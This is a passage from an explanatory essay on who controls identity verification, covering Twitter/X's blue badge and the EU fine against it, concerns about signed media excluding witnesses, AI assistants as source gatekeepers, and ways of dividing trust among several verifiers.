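Some companies have a role in several of these systems. Google makes the most popular browser, issues web certificates, belongs to C2PA, sells phones that sign photographs, and owns Gmail and YouTube. A speaker whom Google wrongly classed as an impostor could have to deal with Google at nearly every step.

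### What happened to Twitter's blue badge

Twitter, now X, introduced its verification badge in 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued over a fake account in his name. It later gave the badge to accounts that were "active, notable, and authentic", as X describes the old criteria. Most belonged to journalists, politicians and other public figures. Twitter's staff therefore judged both whether an account was genuine and whether its owner was notable enough for a badge.

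People were mistaking Twitter's verification badge for an endorsement well before the company changed hands. In 2017 Twitter verified Jason Kessler, who had organised a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. After an outcry, the company acknowledged the confusion and removed the badge from Kessler and several others, although nobody doubted that the accounts were theirs.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 9 November the company began selling the badge for $7.99 a month without checking buyers' identities. The next day, a badged account using the name of the drug company Eli Lilly posted, "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." The real company, which used the account name @LillyPad, apologised for the confusion. Bought and earned badges looked the same in the feed, and users had to click on a badge to find out which kind it was. Lilly's shares fell by about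 4% the day after the post. Many people blamed the post, but other drug companies' shares fell too, so its effect is unclear. Twitter suspended sales within days and resumed them in December. The fee was far too low to meet Spence's condition for keeping impostors out, since $7.99 is very little to pay to impersonate a famous company.

In April 2023 X, then known as Twitter, began removing verification badges from existing holders who didn't subscribe. Under its current rules, a subscriber needs a confirmed phone number and a profile with no signs of deception to get a badge. Subscribers who change their name or photo lose the badge until staff review the account, which makes it harder for an impostor to buy a badge and then adopt a famous name. But X says the badge doesn't mean it has checked the holder's ID. X can also remove a badge at any time without notice, and it won't sell one to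 people it can't deal with under sanctions.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for its checkmark badge and two unrelated breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Polish regulator UKE explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the Act doesn't oblige platforms to verify users, but bars them from misleadingly suggesting that they have. In the text of the decision, which became public in January, the European Commission (2026) uses the phrase "misappropriating the historical meaning" of Twitter's checkmarks as a heading for one of its preliminary findings.

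Before the Commission published its reasoning, a Verfassungsblog article (2025) objected that it seemed to have ignored X's requirement that profiles be non-deceptive. That requirement has some value, but a confirmed phone number shows only that someone has a phone. The same article notes that other platforms still seem to check the identity of people who pay for a badge, so a paid badge can still be meaningful.

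X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. It paid the fine in March, which it could do without giving up the appeal, as TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the other two breaches. By then X had relabelled badge holders in the EU from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

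The US government asked in September to join the case on X's side. Its arguments concern how far EU law can reach American companies and their owner (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A victory on those grounds would cancel the fine without settling whether the badge misled anyone. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision, and the case was still pending in late September (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

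The owner of a mark can therefore change what it certifies almost overnight, but people's assumptions change more slowly. *Renting credibility*, an article by the European consumer group BEUC, reports that X's users still regularly call badge holders "verified users". Impostors benefit from this lag, and the owner has little reason to shorten it if the old reputation helps to sell subscriptions. So far the Commission has only got X to put a new word beside the same blue tick, and X's help page describes the situation as "business as usual".

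The law could place stricter limits on the owners of these systems. In the United States, the owner of a registered certification mark can lose the registration by using the mark for anything other than certifying, or by refusing it to someone who meets the standard. A similar rule for identity badges would probably have forced Twitter to sell its new product under a different symbol, and would have made it harder to take away Kessler's badge.

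### Who gets left out

Civil-liberties groups fear that signed media will exclude people who have old phones, use unusual software or need to stay anonymous, much as Twitter's old badge excluded people who were not famous. Gillmor and Stanley (2024) make this case for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation*, warning of a "technically-enforced oligopoly" on journalistic media. If a child writes an image editor at home that signs files correctly, a newspaper still can't know whether the child guards the key or signs only honest edits, so it will accept files from Adobe or Microsoft instead. Once signed media are the norm, viewers may dismiss a video of police abuse because the person who filmed it couldn't afford the right phone.

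They also worry about who sees the recording first. A witness may want to hear the police account of an incident before revealing that a video exists. If the only trusted editing software runs on a company's servers, the police might get the video from the company.

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, raised related concerns in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. It later pressed for safeguards by taking part in C2PA's work, and it argues that provenance should record how a file was made, not who made it.

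C2PA's core standard reflects part of that argument by letting people sign without giving their name. This addresses the concern about anonymity only as long as nobody penalises them for it. If platforms or audiences start filtering out unnamed sources, as the British law will let users do with accounts, the option to sign without a name will be much less useful.

A reporter in a dangerous country could sign every video with the same pseudonymous key, and viewers could judge three years of work without learning who made it. This doesn't help somebody who happens to film one shooting. The shared key also links all the reporter's videos, so one clip that reveals their identity exposes them as the source of the rest.

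C2PA also lets people remove details such as the location from a credential, while leaving a record that something is missing. That record may make viewers suspicious, since Feng's participants trusted a real picture less when its record was marked "incomplete".

Technology can better address the concern about police access, because a phone can sign and edit a video without uploading it. To prove that the video existed by a certain time, the phone needs to send only a hash to a timestamp service, which never receives the footage. The witness can then publish the video after the police make their statement, although the service may still log the phone's internet address.

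The child's image editor remains a problem. C2PA could waive fees and publish free code, but somebody would still have to do the work of carefully judging whether the program is safe. A checking tool could at least label the child's signature "valid, from a signer we do not know" and let viewers decide how much to trust it.

Gillmor and Stanley of the ACLU would rather people keep judging media by familiar cues, such as who posted a video and whether they had a motive to fake it. They expect the public to adjust after meeting its first deepfakes. Müller and Choong's listening game suggests that people adjust partly by doubting real speech. Judging a recording by its source also favours big publishers, since an unknown witness has no track record. For that witness, a signature from an ordinary phone might be one of the few pieces of evidence that doesn't depend on reputation. The ACLU's argument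 is therefore much stronger against treating unsigned media as suspect than against signing itself.

### When an assistant chooses the sources

A person who asks an AI assistant what the mayor said about the fire may never see the mayor's statement. The assistant selects which sources to search, assesses whether they are genuine and summarises them. Its maker therefore acts as a gatekeeper, and people come to trust the assistant as a speaker in its own right. The mayor's signature does not cover the summary, because it is valid only for her exact words. Unless the assistant also supplies the signed original, the reader must rely on the assistant's account of what she said.

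Researchers have measured some effects of relying on a few models, mostly effects on the variety of what people read. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for climate solutions in 64 different phrasings, 50 times each. They compared models from eight families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They report that models' answers became more alike after this training, including in which solutions appeared, and that a model specially trained on climate preserved a broader range. They also cite an experiment in which 27 models gave a much narrower set of claims than basic web searches did.

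That evidence concerns topics rather than speakers, since the study did not test whether assistants reject genuine newcomers or accept impostors. Peter and colleagues also infer, from the scale at which people use these models, that a few models would again concentrate authority over public knowledge in a few institutions. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) likewise argue, without new data, that people risk handing their judgement to an "oracle". One of their reasons, which bears directly on authentication, is that people judge claims partly by remembering who made them, and an assistant that searches, filters and summarises in one step gives them fewer chances to do so.

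If everybody relies on the same assistant, one mistake can cut a genuine speaker off from their whole audience. Suppose each assistant wrongly treats 2% of genuine speakers as impostors. With one assistant, one genuine speaker in 50 loses everyone, so the average loss is 2% of the audience. If five assistants each serve a fifth of the public and make independent mistakes, the average loss is still 2%, but practically nobody loses their whole audience. This benefit disappears if the five assistants learned from similar data and reject the same speakers.

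Assistants could also make authentication work better. People rarely compare keys or open a credential, but software can check every statement. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether AI agents notice broken chains of signatures and then warn the user or refuse the information, but they report no trial of this. They also warn that agents could together produce material that seems to come from several independent sources. The researchers all work at Google, which would gain from wider trust in AI agents, but they discuss the risk that a few companies' agents will have outsized influence.

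An assistant that checks signatures still needs a trust list, which its maker will normally choose. Users would be better protected if the assistant showed the original statement, named the list it used, and let a separate program repeat the check.

### Ways to divide the power

The simplest way to reduce the power of any one list is to have several. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news organisations, keeps its own list of verified publishers and the certificates they sign with. It rejects certificates that a software company uses to sign for several customers, because listing such a certificate would mark all those customers as verified publishers. A newspaper missing from C2PA's list could still be on IPTC's, or vice versa. But having several lists causes confusion, since the same video can pass in one tool and come up as unknown in another. People could also pick a list that approves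 only speakers they already agree with.

Public logs make certifiers' actions visible without replacing the certifiers. Chrome accepts a web certificate only if it comes with receipts from logs run by at least two different operators, so no single operator can hide a certificate. A trust list could likewise publish every addition, refusal and removal with a reason. Logs make abuse easier to discover but don't prevent it, and an impostor may need only an hour to do harm. Logs that recorded who had obtained a certificate would also endanger witnesses.

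Speakers can avoid asking for a badge by using a domain they own. On the social network Bluesky, a user can make their domain their account name by adding a short record to its settings. Bluesky's software looks up the record, so nobody on its staff has to decide whether the user is important. Institutions can also give their members names under their own domains, as the US Senate does for senators whose names end in senate.gov.

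A domain costs roughly $10 to $20 a year and works well as proof of identity when people already know the name. It protects less well against lookalike domains, which an impostor can register just as easily. The speaker also depends on the companies that run the domain system and on the governments that can give those companies orders. In 2021 the United States seized dozens of web addresses linked to Iran, including the .com address of the state broadcaster Press TV, which continued to publish at its Iranian address.

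Bluesky added a blue tick in April 2025, partly because readers could not always tell which domains to trust. It grants some ticks itself and lets chosen organisations, at first including *The New York Times* and *Wired*, grant others. Readers can tap a tick to see who granted it. Anyone can publish a verification on the underlying network, but Bluesky's app shows ticks only from verifiers the company has approved, and the company said its moderators would review each verification. Other apps on the network can accept different verifiers, but Bluesky keeps most of the control as long as most people use its app.

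How well a group of verifiers works depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose ten verifiers decide independently, everyone applies to all ten, and each verifier vouches for 30% of genuine but little-known speakers and, by mistake, 1% of impostors.

| Rule for showing a tick | Genuine speakers who get one | Impostors who get one |
|---|---|---|
| One particular verifier approves | 30% | 1% |
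| Any of the ten approves | 97% | 9.6% |
| At least two approve | 85% | 0.4% |
| At least three approve | 62% | 0.01% |

Accepting approval from any one of ten verifiers lets in nearly every genuine speaker, but impostors need to fool only the least careful verifier. Certificate authorities on the web have the same weakness. Requiring approval from any two of the ten admits more genuine speakers and fewer impostors than relying on a single verifier, although newcomers must apply to more places and wait longer. The advantage disappears if verifiers copy one another. If nine of them approve anyone *The New York Times* has approved, an impostor who fools one editor there will have ten approvals.
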